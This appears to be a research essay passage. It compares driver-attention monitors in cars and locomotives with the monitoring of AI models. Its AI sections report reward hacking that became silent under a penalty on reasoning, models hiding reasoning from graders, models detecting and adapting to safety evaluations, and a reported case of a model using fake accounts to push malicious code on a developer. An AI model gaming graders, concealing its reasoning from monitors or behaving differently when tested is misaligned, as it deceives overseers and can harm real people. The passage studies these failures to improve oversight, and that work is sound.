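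Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets a stricter test. To earn its top rating, a car must warn a driver whose glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a monitor that met that standard would probably have raised a further alarm. That alarm might not have saved anyone, because BlueCruise had already warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and he soon looked back at the screen.

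The other crash killed two people in Philadelphia a week later. The driver had been drinking and was speeding, and she was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen. When investigators had a man look at a phone held in that position in a similar car, the monitor consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen too.

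The Ford camera could not detect drowsiness. The car's separate drowsiness monitor relied on variations in steering, so it worked only while the driver was steering. With BlueCruise on, neither system would have identified a sleepy driver whose eyes were still open and pointed forward. The only image recorded before the San Antonio crash shows one of the driver's eyes apparently closed and the other half open. The image may have caught a blink, and the NTSB blamed the crash on distraction.

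Even so, the NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a steering sensor better than a steering sensor alone. It recommended that cameras add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road behind it. The European Union has required distraction warnings based on gaze in new models since 2024, and in all new vehicles since July 2026.

### Cameras in the locomotive cab

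Railways are considering cameras too. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, tested two devices for the Federal Railroad Administration in a full-size simulator. Nine passenger-train engineers drove a route designed to make them tired and inattentive. A fixed camera monitored all nine, and five also wore eye-tracking glasses.

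The camera often lost sight of an engineer's face, because engineers shift in their seats and sometimes stand up. They moved more as they tired, so the data got worse when it was needed most. The glasses moved with the wearer but slipped out of position, and they lost track of one engineer's pupils for five minutes. The glasses were also uncomfortable, and the fixed camera raised fears that managers would punish people for what it recorded.

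If a monitor treats eyes it can't detect as closed, as the American truck device did, it will raise false alarms. If it treats them as open, it may miss a person who is slumping in the seat. Using several cameras would reduce the problem but cost more. Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither device, as it stood, could reliably judge an engineer's state from minute to minute.

### Habit, accident and gaming

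The Australian crew and the engineer at Macdona passed the checks out of habit. At Hoxie a wiring fault supplied the responses, and in San Antonio ordinary glances at the road happened to satisfy the rule. Deliberate gaming differs from these cases because the person responds in order to avoid triggering the monitor while doing what it is meant to prevent. It also differs from muting a warning, as European drivers may do, because the monitor stays on and records false evidence of attention.

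Hanging a weight on the steering wheel is clearly gaming the check, and IIHS tests whether cars can resist it. Most of the Tesla evidence is harder to judge. Drivers stopped 126 warnings by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Some may have been keeping their hands free for a phone, while others may have been watching the road with a drink in one hand. The driver with 12 lockouts kept failing the check, so he or she wasn't gaming it successfully, but an equally distracted driver who nudged the wheel on time would have had no lockouts.

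Each cause needs a different remedy. Better wiring stops a machine from answering for a person, and unpredictable timing may weaken a habit, but neither stops someone determined to cheat. The monitor's records can show the same series of on-time responses in all three cases. Investigators needed other evidence to find out which had occurred, such as the signals a train had passed or video of the driver's hands.

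A check of this kind fails when a person or machine can give the right response without being in the state it is supposed to indicate. Before anyone tries to cheat, designers can ask whether someone half asleep or reading a phone could still respond correctly. They should also ask whether an attentive person could fail, as Tesla drivers with a light grip did.

What a check rewards matters more than whether anyone intends to deceive it. Autopilot's warnings penalised slow responses, and drivers learned to respond in time without having to plan a deception. The monitor itself created the adversarial pressure, as training can for an AI model.

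## A Gemini training run that penalised what a monitor reads

Developers train language models partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Some attempts score well by taking a shortcut instead of doing the intended work, like Claude's function that gave right answers only for evenly spaced numbers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

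In one small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

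| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts had become much rarer. The solutions pointed the other way.

The 61% fall is a fall in wording, and the number of shortcuts the model admitted to probably fell by much less. Suppose the run began with 1,000 hacks and the number rose by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions:

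- Start: 1,000 hacks, of which 112 were silent and 888 mentioned
- End: 1,260 hacks, of which 459 were silent and 801 mentioned

On these assumptions, silent hacks quadrupled while openly mentioned ones fell by only 10%. The model may have discussed each shortcut more briefly, or written less about shortcuts it considered but did not take. A perfect reader of the reasoning would have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

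In a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording, though it comes from only one pair of runs. It isn't evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because training can reward shortcuts with or without such a penalty.

### How a penalty produces silence

All of this can happen without the model planning to hide anything. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard coding task. An attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and loses 0.8 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time and shortcuts always pass.

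| Kind of attempt | Number | Average score | Difference from the overall average of 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 0.30 | +0.01 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 36 | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 4 | 1.00 | +0.71 |

Common training methods strengthen whatever led to above-average attempts and weaken whatever led to below-average ones, so they strengthen the four silent shortcuts by far the most. Those attempts may have been silent only because some reasoning happens to leave the shortcut out, but after many rounds silence becomes common. The model need not represent the penalty or the grader for this to happen, just as a moth need not know about birds to evolve camouflage.

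Without the penalty, both kinds of shortcut would score 1. Training would still favour shortcuts over honest work, but it would not favour silence about them. A penalty based on the code itself would lower both scores equally, provided the grader could recognise shortcuts. Repairing the tests would remove the reward for shortcuts.

The Gemini figures can't rule out planned concealment. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode in which Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to avoid detection by a grader but did not write that reasoning in its scratchpad. A monitor of the text would have missed it, whether the model left it out deliberately or out of habit.

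### Written reasoning as a self-report

Written reasoning is more like a driver's self-rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale than like activations, although both reasoning and activations come from inside the process that produces an answer. Training can change the words a model writes in its reasoning without changing its behaviour. Similarly, if a haulage company docked pay for every rating of 8 or 9, the average rating would soon fall, but the drivers would be as tired as before and the company could no longer use the ratings to find out who was tired.

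The comparison with self-rating is limited because a driver can steer well without rating his sleepiness, whereas a language model often needs its written reasoning to solve a hard problem. The model reads back what it has written as it works, and this dependence is a large part of why the text is informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described this kind of monitoring as a fragile opportunity, recommended investing in it, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

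The dependence is now weakening. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A plan to take a shortcut could easily be simpler than a 40-minute competition problem.

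AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, and there are no figures on how often they do it unasked. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

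Avoiding penalties on reasoning will therefore not be enough to keep it readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that a model's control over its reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described above, and with training on text written by models. OpenAI acknowledges that this control and the ability to solve problems without writing out the steps are imperfect measures of how well a monitor will work, but it expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

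How much this matters depends on what other evidence there is. A reviewer can often spot a coding shortcut in the code. But Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

### What training can change that a driver cannot

Escalated warnings to the Tesla drivers fell by 64% in a month, but the drivers took their hands off the wheel more often around warnings. In both cases the measured sign improved and the behaviour did not, because an easier response than the intended one was enough to pass the monitor's check.

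Training shapes behaviour much more strongly than a month of driving does. The Tesla drivers learned from an average of about 275 warnings each. A training run can score far more attempts and adjust the model after every batch. A habit acquired in training also goes into every copy of the finished model, whereas each driver's habit stayed in one car.

Drivers also have their own reason to stay awake. Most know that if they learn to silence a drowsiness alarm and then fall asleep, they may die, so they partly share the monitor's purpose. A training score, by contrast, includes only what the grader measures. If the score doesn't reward a model for being easy to monitor, training does nothing to preserve that property.

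The most important difference between drivers and models is that training can change a model's internal signals as well as its words, because it adjusts the weights that produce the model's activations. A driver can learn to nudge a steering wheel, but practice will hardly change what his eyelids do as he falls asleep. Researchers have found that training against an activation monitor can also improve the monitor's score without removing the behaviour, though some monitors are more vulnerable than others.

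Activations are still harder to spoil by accident than written reasoning, because a penalty on words acts most directly on the words. In the episode that IST describes, the internal evidence remained even though none appeared in the scratchpad.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers usually measure a monitor's detection rate on staged cases, because real ones are rare. This works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes OpenAI admitting something similar about its own models.

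For Mythos 5.2's system card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals went through transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages themselves come from a kind of monitor, and nobody has independent proof of which transcripts it judged correctly.

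cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in direction or in size. The omission matters for every error rate measured in such tests. Suppose an agent sabotages 2% of the tasks it treats as real and 0.2% of those it suspects are tests. It suspects a test in 90% of test tasks and 5% of real ones. Suppose also that a probe catches 90% of sabotage when the agent suspects a test, perhaps because it partly responds to signs of play-acting, and 60% when it does not.

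| Per 100,000 tasks | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Acts of sabotage | 380 | 1,910 |
| Caught by the probe | 282 | 1,149 |
| Detection rate | 74% | 60% |
| Missed | 98 | 761 |

The detection rate from the tests looks only moderately too high, but in use the probe misses almost eight times as many cases as the tests suggested. A silent trial on real traffic can still measure the false alarm rate, but checking the detection rate is harder because the operator does not know which real cases the probe missed.

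Conversely, a model may behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere if it thinks nobody real will be hurt. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve malicious code.

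Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A written remark such as "this is probably a test" is therefore another self-report, and a poor reason to dismiss a bad result. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

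Good results are just as hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. Sleep researchers had much less of this trouble, because the men in the 42-hour experiment lapsed even though they knew they were being tested.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also spoil a probe during training. If the examples of misbehaviour all come from staged scenarios and the harmless examples come from ordinary traffic, training may produce a probe that detects staged scenarios rather than misbehaviour. The probe would still do very well on new staged scenarios.

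### Whether to train on internal signals

A developer who finds deception or cheating in a model's activations may want to train it out by penalising the monitor's score. The argument against this is that a monitor can't stay independent of a model trained to satisfy it. If the score falls, the developer can no longer tell from it whether the behaviour has gone or the model now represents it in a way the monitor misses. Anthropic avoided penalising the feature scores it collected while training Mythos Preview.

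Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This strengthens the argument, because if written reasoning becomes less informative, activations will be worth more as evidence, and a developer who makes them unreliable will have less other evidence to rely on.

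The argument for training on internal signals is that a grader that sees only answers will reward any fault it can't recognise, including a shortcut the answer doesn't reveal. An internal signal might let training target the cause of a fault before it shows up in an answer. Refusing to train on the signal also has a downside if it leaves the model with more faults, even well-recorded ones.

Complete separation is not possible either. A developer who investigates alarms, repairs the tasks that caused them, retrains the model and releases the version with the fewest alarms has let the monitor influence the result. But choosing among ten versions exerts far less pressure than penalising the score on every attempt in a long training run, so the degree of separation still matters a lot.

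Developers who want to train on these signals can add safeguards. They can hold back a second monitor, built from different examples, that never affects training. Suppose alarms from the training monitor fall from 10% of attempts to 1%. If the second monitor's alarms stay at 9%, the model has probably learned to avoid triggering the first monitor, and the developer should discard that version. If they also fall to 1%, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because two monitors that read the same activations may fail together. Developers could also limit how much of the training uses the signal and keep a copy of the model from before that training began.

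The strongest safeguard is evidence that depends on neither monitor. Google could tell that its penalty had removed mentions of hacking from the reasoning without stopping the hacking, because the solutions still showed signs of it. Invented facts can also be checked against outside sources. For faults like these, careful experiments with internal signals on models that no one intends to release seem reasonable. Strategic deception has no such independent check yet. A developer who trained a deception score down to zero could not find out whether the model had become honest, and would have lost one of the few tools that might have helped.
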